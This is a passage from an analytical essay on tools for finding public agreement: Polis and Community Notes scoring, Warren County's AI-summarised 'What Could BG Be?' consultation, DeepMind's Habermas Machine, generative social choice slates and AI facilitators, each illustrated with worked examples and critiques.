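The product favors the lopsided version because it effectively counts pairs of supporters from opposite groups. With 100 participants, even support gives 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs, while lopsided support gives 30 × 30 = 900. Remesh, another consultation platform, instead uses the lowest level of support in any group, and would rank the even version first, with 0.60 against 0.43. That seems closer to what most people mean by agreement across groups.

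### How much depends on the groups

Both platforms calculate their scores using groups that have already been defined. On Remesh the organiser usually names the groups in advance (Israelis and Palestinians, for example), but on Polis they come from the clustering, so they depend on which statements people happened to submit.

Suppose most of the statements had been about fares rather than routes, and fares had divided the same 100 residents into two groups of 50, each with 40 supporters of the hospital route and 35 supporters of the earlier bus. The hospital route would then score (41/52)², or about 0.62, and the earlier bus would score (36/52)², or about 0.48. The ranking would reverse even though nobody had changed a vote on either statement. The 20 people who oppose the hospital route would no longer form a group, so they could no longer keep its score low.

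The groups may also not correspond to anything that participants would recognise. The software tries only two to five groups, so it always produces at least two, even if opinions vary smoothly. A disagreement that doesn't show up on the map's two axes can't shape the groups.

The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups and recommends thinking carefully about the clustering method. The project's *Opinion Groups* argues for keeping the groups anyway because they let participants see where they stand and what people who think differently tend to believe. That is a good reason to show participants the groups, but a weaker reason to let a single grouping determine which statements rank highest.

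Blair and colleagues propose a way to score statements without relying on one set of groups. To score a statement, their method takes every statement in turn, splits the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't, and checks how well the statement being scored does on both sides. The final score is the average over all these splits. In one version, a statement scores highly if the people who approve of it disagree with each other about many other things. In tests on French presidential election data and on Polis conversations, the new scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than those from the Polis method.

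This is a clear improvement, but the score still depends on what people submit. Every split gets equal weight in the average, so if residents write fifty statements about parking and two about disabled access, agreement across the parking divide will count for far more than agreement across the divide over disabled access.

### Community Notes

The social network X uses a related idea, partly inspired by Polis, to decide which user-written corrections to show beneath posts. Volunteers propose notes and rate each other's as helpful or not. Rather than sorting raters into groups, the system, called Community Notes, gives each rater a position on a scale of viewpoints, which it works out from the ratings themselves. In its basic form, the model predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n* as

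*μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤfₙ*

Here *μ* is the general average and *iᵤ* is how generous the rater tends to be. The product *fᵤfₙ* is large when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The remaining term, *iₙ*, is the support for the note that its raters' viewpoints don't explain. The basic rule shows a note when *iₙ* reaches about 0.4.

The bus example can be used to compare this with Polis. Suppose the 80 raters are at +1 on the scale and the 20 are at −1, a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, *μ* is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous. If all of the 80 like a note and none of the 20 do, the model fits the ratings perfectly with *fₙ* = 0.5 and *iₙ* = 0.3, so the note stays hidden. A note that 70 per cent of each side likes has *fₙ* = 0 and *iₙ* = 0.5, and X shows it. (The real system also penalises large estimates and has many extra rules.) As with Polis, the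 larger side gets no advantage from its size. But *iₙ* here depends on the average of the two sides' support rather than the product, so one side's opposition lowers a note's score without bringing it close to zero.

Visible notes seem to reduce the spread of misleading posts. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) studied about 40,000 posts for which notes had been proposed, and estimated the effect of a visible note by comparison with similar posts that had none. Reposts fell by nearly half after a note appeared. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because most people who were going to share the post had done so before enough raters agreed on a note. Waiting for agreement across viewpoints takes time, but the delay matters much less for a county planning the next 25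 years than for a viral rumour.

### Bowling Green, Kentucky

Organisers of Polis conversations with thousands of participants used to have to screen statements and write up the results by hand, which was hard work. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) explored whether language models could take over some of this work, and found that the amount of text the models could take in at once limited the quality of the results. That limit is now much less of a problem. In February and March 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, ran a Polis conversation called "What Could BG Be?" and used a language model to make sense of it.

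The county expects rapid growth by 2050 and wanted to know what residents hoped for. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, describes how clergy, teachers, business owners and other trusted local people first held conversations in living rooms so that residents would believe somebody meant to listen. The online conversation then ran for 33 days and drew nearly 8,000 people. According to WNKY's *What Could BG Be?*, a local television report, residents contributed 3,940 unique ideas and 1,034,868 votes.

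That is about 130 votes per person, a lot for a public consultation. Even so, each person saw only a small fraction of the ideas, so around 97 per cent of the vote matrix would have been empty. The average idea received about 260 votes.

Google's Sensemaker sorted residents' ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, summarised them and highlighted where residents agreed, disagreed or were split. Volunteers screened out ideas that were obscene, off-topic or repetitive, and residents' votes measured agreement, so the AI did less than some of the publicity suggests. StateScoop's *Kentucky city wraps AI project collecting community planning feedback* reports that Sensemaker produced the report in minutes instead of days or weeks. Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050 findings revealed* (2025) reports that arts and culture attracted the most ideas, with 644, followed by infrastructure and transport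 with 574.

More than 80 per cent of voters supported 2,370 of the 3,940 ideas. Nearly everyone wanted more medical specialists, so that patients wouldn't have to travel to Nashville. Nearly everyone also wanted the city to preserve historic buildings and reuse empty shops before building new ones. But 80 per cent support overall doesn't guarantee cross-group agreement. The hospital route in the earlier example has 80 per cent support, yet one resident in five belongs to a group that unanimously rejects it.

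**Who took part.** Lukensmeyer puts participation at roughly 10 per cent of the community, which is about right if the community is the city, with its some 75,000 people. But the conversation was open to the whole county, according to Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*, and StateScoop gives the area's population as 150,000. That makes the share closer to 5 per cent, which is still impressive for a local planning exercise.

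It is harder to know whether the 8,000 were typical. Lukensmeyer writes that their demographics "closely mirrored the community" but gives no figures. The living-room conversations may well have brought in people who never attend public meetings, but they still chose to take part, and a group can match the county in age and income while being unusually interested in its future. The results are good evidence of what several thousand engaged residents want but weaker evidence about the other 95 per cent, so Lukensmeyer's claim that the process gave local leaders a "mandate" seems too strong.

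**Use in the county's plans.** The results went first to volunteers on the BG 2050 project, who were due to make recommendations to county leaders in late 2025. By April 2026, planners had combined the votes with the volunteers' draft initiatives and arranged them under the headings of the county's next comprehensive plan, which guides zoning and public investment and is due in 2027. They also created a "consensus index", which fixes the problem with the 80 per cent figure by measuring how evenly support is spread across clusters of respondents rather than how popular an idea is overall.

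The planners found broad support for sidewalks, farmland protection and a wider range of housing. Residents disliked the idea of more billboards along the interstate or branding Bowling Green as an "AI capital". A committee would use these findings as a starting point for writing the plan's vision and goals. A year after the vote, residents' ideas had reached the people drafting the plan, but the county hadn't yet adopted one.

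### "We the People"

Bowling Green inspired a national project by Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, an organisation founded by the pollster Scott Rasmussen. The project recruited 2,409 people, at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts, to discuss freedom and equality. In KET's *"What Could BG Be" Goes Nationwide*, Rasmussen describes the sample as random and balanced by age, race, party, education and other characteristics. Such a sample is a much better guide to public opinion than an open website.

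The format was different too. Participants answered open questions, such as what freedom meant to them, and an AI asked follow-up questions, such as what in their lives had led them to that view. They then read and responded to what others had said. Finally, they voted on propositions that AI had generated from the conversations, as Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* explains. Participants write the statements themselves on Polis, so having AI write them gives the model much more influence over what people can agree on.

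Napolitan News Service's *Napolitan Institute's 'We the People' Initiative Unveils What Freedom and Equality Means* (2025) reports that 94 per cent of participants felt represented in the conversation. Civic Tech Field Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?* (2026) reports that the share who felt heard by other Americans rose from 40 to 68 per cent. Neither figure shows that anyone in power listened.

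The project ended with a Declaration of American Ideals, which the institute presented to the American Philosophical Society in April 2026. To be included, a statement needed approval from the representatives of at least two thirds of congressional districts, according to Rasmussen's Townhall column *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (2026).

The rule may be less demanding than it sounds. Suppose each district has five representatives and approves a statement when at least three of them do. If 60 per cent of Americans support the statement and are spread evenly across the country, about 68 per cent of districts should approve it, which is just enough for it to pass. It would pass even if the other 40 per cent all belonged to one political party and opposed it. The rule therefore guards against agreement confined to one region, but offers little protection against the partisan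 divisions that the project set out to overcome.

### Agreement on easy statements

A system that ranks statements by cross-group agreement will tend to favour vague ones, because each group can read its own meaning into them. Rasmussen concludes that the overwhelming majority of Americans still embrace the country's founding ideals. That may be true, but few people in any country would vote against freedom, and two people can both endorse it while one means lower taxes and the other means access to abortion.

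Agreement can also be easy because participants don't have to make trade-offs. A Polis participant can agree with a hundred expensive ideas, and the votes don't record which one they would give up first. In Bowling Green, support for cycle lanes and trails was broad but became more mixed when projects involved large tax rises or took space from cars. Residents widely agreed on the need for affordable housing but were divided over using rent regulation, mandates and taxes to provide it.

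Sam Ford, whose firm helped run the Bowling Green project, reasonably asked StateScoop why people rush to look for disagreements when they could act on the many things they already agree about. If nearly everyone wants more medical specialists and nobody is working on it, learning this is useful even though it isn't surprising. A politician who assumed the subject was divisive might have avoided it. But 2,370 popular ideas are too many for one plan, so someone still has to choose among them.

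Other methods handle that choice better. When people broadly agree with the options but have different priorities, Small and colleagues recommend All Our Ideas, a platform that shows participants two ideas at a time and makes them pick one. Organisers could also include the cost in the statement. "Start the first bus an hour earlier and raise fares by 5 per cent to pay for it" will get less support than the earlier bus alone, but the council will learn more from the votes.

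### A just demand from one group

Suppose the group of 20 consists of wheelchair users and their families, and they all agree with the statement "Every bus should have a ramp". The other 80 residents vote against it because of the cost. The score is 21/22 × 1/82, or about 0.01, even lower than the score of the hospital route. Because the groups' scores are multiplied, any group can veto a statement, including the majority. The score can help stop a majority from imposing something on a minority, but it doesn't help a minority that needs the majority to change.

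This biases the score towards the status quo. A demand for equal treatment often begins with support from one group and opposition from everyone else, so any ranking by cross-group agreement will put it near the bottom. The order in which people see statements adds to the problem, because a statement with 20 per cent support gets about a twelfth of the weight of one with 70 per cent support, other things being equal. It may regain some weight if it separates the groups well, but fewer people are likely to see it and have a chance to change their minds.

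The Polis designers answer that the software reports more than consensus. It also lists the statements that best represent each group's views, based partly on how many times more likely the group's members are to agree than everyone else. For the statement about ramps, that ratio is 21/22 divided by 1/82, or about 78, so it would almost certainly appear at or near the top of the small group's list. Small and colleagues describe preserving opinion groups and minority dissent as one of the platform's main strengths.

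This is a good answer only if decision-makers read the whole report and not just the list of consensus statements, which makes the best headline. It also depends on wheelchair users forming a group. If there are 20 of them among 8,000 participants, and they disagree with each other about parking, taxes and schools, clustering into five or fewer groups is unlikely to put them together.

Votes also don't show whether the losing side could accept a decision. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) discusses a tradition that defines consensus as "unity, not unanimity", a kind of agreement that counting votes may not capture and voting may even undermine. Some of the 80 residents might accept the ramps without voting for them, particularly after hearing from someone who can't board the bus, but Polis gives them no way to have that conversation.

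## Group statements written by AI

Polis can find agreement only on statements that someone has submitted. Suppose some residents want the new bus to pass the hospital and others want it to pass the industrial estate. If nobody suggests serving the estate at shift changes and the hospital the rest of the day, the votes will show a divided town. A language model given both sides' comments could write that proposal as a group statement, a text meant to express what a group's members can jointly endorse.

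Some researchers are wary of having AI write group statements. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that discovers consensus among positions people have written from AI that generates the consensus itself. The first kind corrects people's mistaken beliefs about one another, while the second risks replacing the deliberation it should support. They argue that a group that agrees without deliberating misses the civic learning that makes agreement valuable.

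This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Enríquez and colleagues themselves cite a system that writes consensus statements as an example of AI identifying agreement. Ruling out new text can also exclude options that many people would support. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could choose only between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union. An intermediate option might have had much more support.

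### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-tested system for writing group statements is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It is an AI "caucus mediator", which collects each person's views privately and then proposes a text to the whole group, whose members never talk to each other.

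1. Each member, usually one of five, spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. A generative model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller "reward model" predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a way of counting ranked votes, and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several statements to show the group.
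5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their real rankings.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The machine writes revised statements using the critiques, the original opinions and the earlier winner. The members rank these too, and then choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

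The researchers trained the reward model on rankings by earlier participants, broken down into pairs. For each person, the model gives every statement *x* a score *r*(*x*), and the predicted probability that the person prefers *x* to *y* is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. The model therefore simulates an election before the real one, so people don't have to read dozens of drafts. Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed.

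### A small election

The Schulze method compares candidates two at a time. Suppose five residents rank three statements about a bus route. Under A, the bus would go past the hospital, under C it would go past the estate, and under B the service would be split between the two.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

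Three of the five residents prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C. B beats each rival in a direct contest, so it wins under the Schulze method. An election that eliminates the candidate in last place would instead drop B, which has the fewest first choices, and then elect A by three votes to two.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest victory. With three statements, this means ignoring the narrowest of the three results. The method also works well with near-duplicates, which matters because a language model asked for 16 drafts may write the same compromise several times. If people could vote only for their favourite, those drafts would split the vote.

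However, the method doesn't protect minorities. If the fifth resident ranked A first, B second and C third, A would have three first choices and beat both rivals by three votes to two. The compromise would lose even though nobody ranked it last. On Polis, a united group can keep a statement's score low, but here a majority that shares a first choice wins. Any protection for the other two residents has to come from the drafting and the critiques. Designers could also change the counting rule. An earlier version of the system tried several, from one that weighed everyone's preferences equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied member.

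### What the experiments found

The 2024 study involved 5,734 adults in the UK. In one experiment, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each as the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus if the group preferred their statement. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. This experiment did not include a round of critiques.

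Participants preferred the machine's statement to an amateur mediator's 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead, and the study included no professional mediators. The machine also wrote longer statements (126 words on average, compared with 105), and length affected people's ratings, but people still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers accounted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The panel saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The paper's summary nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages, which seems to slightly overstate the results.

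In three further cohorts, totalling 1,692 people, between 64 and 68 per cent of choices favoured the statement revised in response to critiques over the initial one. To test whether people simply preferred a text they had worked on, the researchers asked another 245 people to write critiques and then rank statements, only some of which took the critiques into account. The groups preferred the statements that did.

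Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of an issue, so a five-person group scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one. Across the three cohorts, the average score rose by about eight points, the same rise as if one in five groups split three to two had moved to four to one. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

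To test whether reading other people's opinions was enough to make groups converge, the researchers had 372 people rate each other's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement in those groups didn't change. Groups did converge similarly when they preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's, which suggests that the effect depends on having a mediator rather than on having an AI. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

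### Minority opinions before and after the critiques

About 77 per cent of the discussions in the three main cohorts began with some disagreement. To see whose views ended up in the statements, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. They estimated the mix of majority and minority opinions that would put a statement at its position on the line.

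On average, the minority made up 29 per cent of a group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale where the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, the statement moves from 0.42 to 0.28. This is probably because the first draft appeals mostly to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision makes concessions.

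The minority view gained weight in the group statements, but the members themselves tended to move towards the majority view. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

The weights are also a fairly crude measure. A statement's position on the line doesn't show whether it includes the minority's reasons or the one condition a dissenter cared about. For individual opinions, position correlated at 0.64 with how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed, which is good enough for averages but not for checking a particular statement.

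### The UK sample

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test the machine on a more representative group, the researchers and the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses the data, describes groups of four or five people who considered four candidate statements at a time.

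The participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as the online recruits had, and agreement within groups rose again. Every group discussed the same questions, so the researchers could also check whether views in separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
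| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for prisons and asylum than for the other three issues. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no significant link between which way the statements leaned and which way groups' views shifted. This is reassuring, but a modest bias could easily go undetected in a sample of 200, so it remains unclear whether an AI mediator can persuade people.

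The researchers call this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no expert testimony or fact-finding, and participants spent about 15 minutes on each question. It is better evidence that the machine works for a cross-section of the public than that the machine could replace an assembly.

### Larger groups and real stakes

None of these experiments tested a group of more than five, a binding decision or live conversation. Even the people who read each other's opinions couldn't reply to them. Because the decisions weren't binding, participants had little reason to be insincere. In a real dispute, someone might write an extreme opinion or critique to pull the statement their way. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the machine relies on participants being sincere, and that people who use it repeatedly may learn how to manipulate it.

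No independent team seems to have repeated the main experiment. The closest later test is *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), in which groups of three chatted live about how to divide real money between charities. People rated how heard they felt at 4.5 on average without an AI facilitator and 4.4 with one. The AI guided the conversation instead of drafting a group statement, so the result doesn't contradict the 2024 findings, but it is a reason not to assume they apply to live discussion.

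The 2026 paper has no new experiment, but it discusses what might go wrong in larger groups. One worry is that an AI-written statement meant to win endorsement from 1,000 people will be short and bland. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem on a platform where AI agents write and rank statements for absent users. It compared ten ways of producing a single statement, and none was best at both representing the participants and giving policymakers something to act on. This evidence is suggestive at best, because language models judged the results and the comparison covered only ten deliberations.

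Tessler and colleagues propose dividing large groups into small ones. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which makes the process easier to check than a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

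Counting majorities within majorities can let a minority decide the outcome. If six of ten people can decide a table's position, six of ten tables a cluster's, and six of ten clusters the outcome, then 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people could prevail over the other 784. They would have to sit at exactly the right tables, which random seating would make less likely, and a machine that writes compromises should make the result less extreme. Still, agreement at each level doesn't guarantee agreement among all thousand people.

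### A slate of statements

Another approach, which Fish and colleagues call "generative social choice", uses a language model to write a short list, or slate, of statements instead of a single text. The statements may contradict each other, and each should represent an equal share of the participants.

Suppose 100 residents want a slate of five statements. Any group of 20 is then large enough to deserve one. More generally, with *n* people and *k* statements, a group needs at least *n*/*k* members. Fish and colleagues call the guarantee "balanced justified representation". A slate meets it if each person can be assigned to one statement, with about *n*/*k* people per statement, so that no group of *n*/*k* or more people would all rate some other possible statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below that level.

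The 20 wheelchair users and relatives who all wanted ramps in the earlier Polis example would be just large enough a group to qualify. Here the other 80 residents can't veto their demand. But the guarantee would not cover a group of 19, and it only rules out ignoring a large group completely. The slate can still pass if only one of the 20 gets a suitable statement.

The method puts two kinds of query to a language model:

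- **A discriminative query** predicts how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement.
- **A generative query** asks for the statement that does best with a given number of people in a group. With the number set to 20, it looks for the statement that its twentieth-keenest supporter likes as much as possible.

The software first requests the statement that does best with 20 of the 100 residents. It adds that statement to the slate, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, and removes those people from the pool. It then repeats the process with the remaining 80, and so on until it has five statements.

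To prove that this works, suppose the process ignored a group of 20 people who would all have rated a ramp statement at 5 or higher. At the start of the first round in which the software removed any of them, all 20 were still there, so the ramp statement was available and its twentieth-highest rating would have been at least 5. The software chose a statement that did at least as well, so everyone it removed in that round, including at least one member of the group, rated the chosen statement at 5 or higher. This contradicts the assumption that the process ignored the group.

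The proof assumes that the model answers every query perfectly, which no language model does. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), proves a weaker guarantee for imperfect answers, which degrades gradually as the errors grow. It also limits the slate's total length in words instead of fixing the number of statements. Under a naive version of that rule, if nine people held one opinion and one person held the opposite, the slate could give each opinion a statement of the same length, which would make the group look evenly split. The paper's version gives the nine people's opinion nine tenths of the words.

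Opinions from a whole country won't fit into a single prompt, but Fish and colleagues prove that random samples are enough if people's preferences have some structure, and that the sample size needn't grow with the population. It does grow quickly with the number of statements on the slate.

### The abortion pilot

Fish and colleagues tested the method in August 2024 on abortion, a subject with no obvious compromise. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views, and the system used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn the answers into five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

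Another 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their views. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

Those are impressive results for such a divisive topic, but the format explains much of them. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write five representative statements without the special procedure, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings. The average rating was 5.15 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 5.31 with the procedure. The procedure's advantage was clearer when the researchers looked for ignored groups. The largest group that would have been better served by a statement from the other slate had five members for the procedure's slate and nine for the simpler one. A group would need 20 members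 to violate the guarantee. This check covered only statements that people had rated, so it can't show that the slate met the guarantee against every possible statement.

The model's predictions were reasonably accurate. They were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale, and when two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time.

### One text or several

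A slate of statements and a consensus text are useful for different things. If a council wants to know what residents think about abortion, a single statement that all of them could sign would probably contain little information, while five statements would show where they disagree and roughly how many hold each view. But a slate doesn't resolve the disagreement. If two districts want to send the bus company a joint letter, they need one text that both can accept.

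A slate also doesn't show which compromises people would accept. Someone whose assigned statement favours the hospital route might also have accepted the split service, but the slate records only the position that fits them best. With the Habermas Machine, people rank compromises, which gives the council that information. An organiser could use both, starting with a slate to show the main positions and then having a mediator draft compromises between them.

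### Is consensus the right aim?

A statement that everyone endorses can hide a conflict instead of resolving it. In the 2024 study's surveys after each question, people reported no change in their views 60 per cent of the time, yet 67 per cent of the time they chose the group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so in at least a quarter of cases someone preferred the group statement without reporting any change of mind. The statement may have expressed their view better than they had, or it may have been vague enough for them to read their own view into it.

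Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground needn't mean a shared opinion. A statement can also say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which gives the members an agenda for their next discussion or vote. This is a good answer in principle, but the machine selects the statements that it predicts people will endorse, and they may prefer a pleasant text that glosses over their disagreement to an honest account of it. An organiser who wants the disagreement recorded should ask for it explicitly.

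Critics also object that people can endorse a text without giving reasons to one another. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. On Volpe's reading, Habermas thinks people should be free to question each other's claims and have to justify their own, but doesn't think discussion should be steered towards consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post on the 2024 study, similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation.

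The machine's defenders can point out that participants give reasons in their opinions and critiques, and that writing privately protects them from social pressure. In the surveys, people often said they had learned about other viewpoints. But the reasons reach the other members only through the machine's text, and nobody has to answer them. Another problem for the defenders is that people who rated each other's opinions, and so read everyone's reasons in full, didn't converge, while people who read a group statement did. The machine may present the reasons better, or people may converge because they have a common text to focus on, regardless of the reasons. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and only the first looks much like deliberation.

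This matters less if the AI's draft is one stage in a longer process. A human facilitator could edit the draft, then give it to an assembly as something specific to argue about. Treating the statement as the product of deliberation would be harder to justify if the members had never spoken to each other.

People can only rank the drafts they see, and a single model writes all of them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that choosing the training data, what to optimise and how to count votes all build in a view of what deliberation is for. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that people may trust the machine because they misunderstand these choices and think it more objective than it is. The participants knew that an algorithm had written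 the statements, but this doesn't mean they knew how it chose them.

Critiques give participants some control because they lead to a new draft, but participants can't critique drafts that the simulated election has already discarded. On the HABERMOLT platform, each user's agent can add a candidate statement if an important position appears to be missing, and a platform could also let people do this themselves. For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on each other's statements alongside the AI's slate. The organiser would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed a large group that the slate didn't represent.

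## Deliberation with AI in the conversation

People who use the Habermas Machine never talk to each other. Other systems put AI into a live conversation, where it divides speaking time, asks questions or passes points from one group to another while the people make the arguments.

A conversation has to meet several conditions to count as deliberation. The forty residents choosing a bus route need information, because most of them didn't know about the hospital shuttle when they arrived. They need an equal voice, so that the night-shift nurse gets as good a hearing as a retired lawyer who enjoys public speaking. They have to give one another reasons and be open to changing their minds in response. McKinney and Chwalisz add that participants need to understand the values and emotions behind each other's claims, which is much harder for software to arrange than equal speaking time.

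### Measuring deliberation

The simplest measure of deliberation is opinion change, which deliberative polls already record. Organisers get a more reliable figure if they also survey a control group that didn't deliberate, since a news story could change people's opinions that week. They can measure knowledge gain with a factual quiz before and after. Neither measure covers what happened in the conversation, so someone who gave in to a bully would also count as having changed their opinion.

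In the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003, coders rate each demand on how fully the speaker justifies it, whether the justification appeals to the common good, and how respectfully the speaker treats other people and their counterarguments. "Send the bus west" gets the lowest score for justification, and adding "because the night shift has no other way home" raises it. The index can favour articulate people, though, because coders may miss a good reason in a halting personal story.

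The Deliberative Reason Index (Niemeyer et al., 2024) measures how consistently a group's members connect their reasons to their choices. Each participant rates a list of considerations, such as "night workers have no alternative", and ranks the policy options. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at −0.5, at least one of them probably isn't connecting reasons to choices. The index rises as the two correlations get closer across all pairs. A divided group can therefore score well if its members disagree about the options because they disagree about the considerations.

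Enríquez and colleagues suggest both indices as benchmarks for AI-assisted deliberation. Most experiments so far have used easier measures, such as whether the group agreed, whether it got the right answer, or how its members felt.

### Managing turns on video

The automated moderator that Fishkin was working on by 2020 is now the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the system, which its authors built. A room ideally holds 8 to 15 people on video. Anyone who wants to speak clicks a button to join a queue that everybody can see, and gets 45 seconds. An urgent interruption lasts 15 seconds and pauses the speaker's clock. If someone has been silent for about three minutes, the software privately invites them to speak, sometimes by mentioning the argument on the agenda that the group has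 discussed least. Participants vote on when to move to the next topic.

Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* calls the platform "AI-assisted", but much of the assistance comes from a timer and a speaking queue. Language processing supplies live transcripts, tracks which arguments have come up, and flags possible abuse to a human supervisor. The designers also tested a queue that gave quieter people priority less visibly. It divided speaking time slightly more equally, but they chose the visible queue because people preferred to see how it worked.

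More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. In a Finnish trial, researchers randomly assigned participants to meet in person or on an ordinary video call, both with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. An audio-only trial in Nepal mostly found the same. Gelauff and colleagues report both results from studies still under review.

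This is good evidence that an organiser can do without a moderator in every room and still see the usual shifts in opinion. It is weaker evidence about the quality of participants' reasons, and a trial with a few hundred people could miss a modest difference. The developers also admit they haven't managed to reproduce the coffee breaks and shared meals where participants in a physical assembly get to know each other.

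### AI facilitators that join the discussion

A facilitator who speaks can do more than a queue. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. At those rates, providing a facilitator for each of 1,000 small groups for one day would cost at least $1.5 million. Several teams have tested whether a language model could do the job in text chats.

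Two of the experiments use a "hidden profile", a puzzle in which researchers divide the facts among a group's members so that nobody's own facts point to the best option. The group can find that option only by pooling what its members know. Because the puzzle has a correct answer, unlike most political questions, researchers can check whether a discussion improved the decision.

Alsobay and colleagues put 1,475 people into 281 groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event. Each group had no help, a single message encouraging members to share information, an untrained human facilitator, or OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, a moderate to large effect (0.61 standard deviations). Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the AI's groups, compared with 47 per cent of the human facilitators'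 groups and 39 per cent of those without help. The AI addressed someone by name in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the human facilitators.

None of this led to better decisions. Of the groups with the AI's help, 23 per cent chose the best city, against 31 per cent of the groups without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet in 63 per cent of the groups with the AI's help, the facts that members had mentioned favoured the best city, so many groups raised the right facts but didn't give them enough weight.

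In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. After each new message, one model scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or argue against an emerging consensus. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, a second model wrote the message. The facilitator didn't know which candidate was best. Without a facilitator, 32.6 per cent of groups chose the right candidate, compared with 56.5 per cent of groups with one, whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

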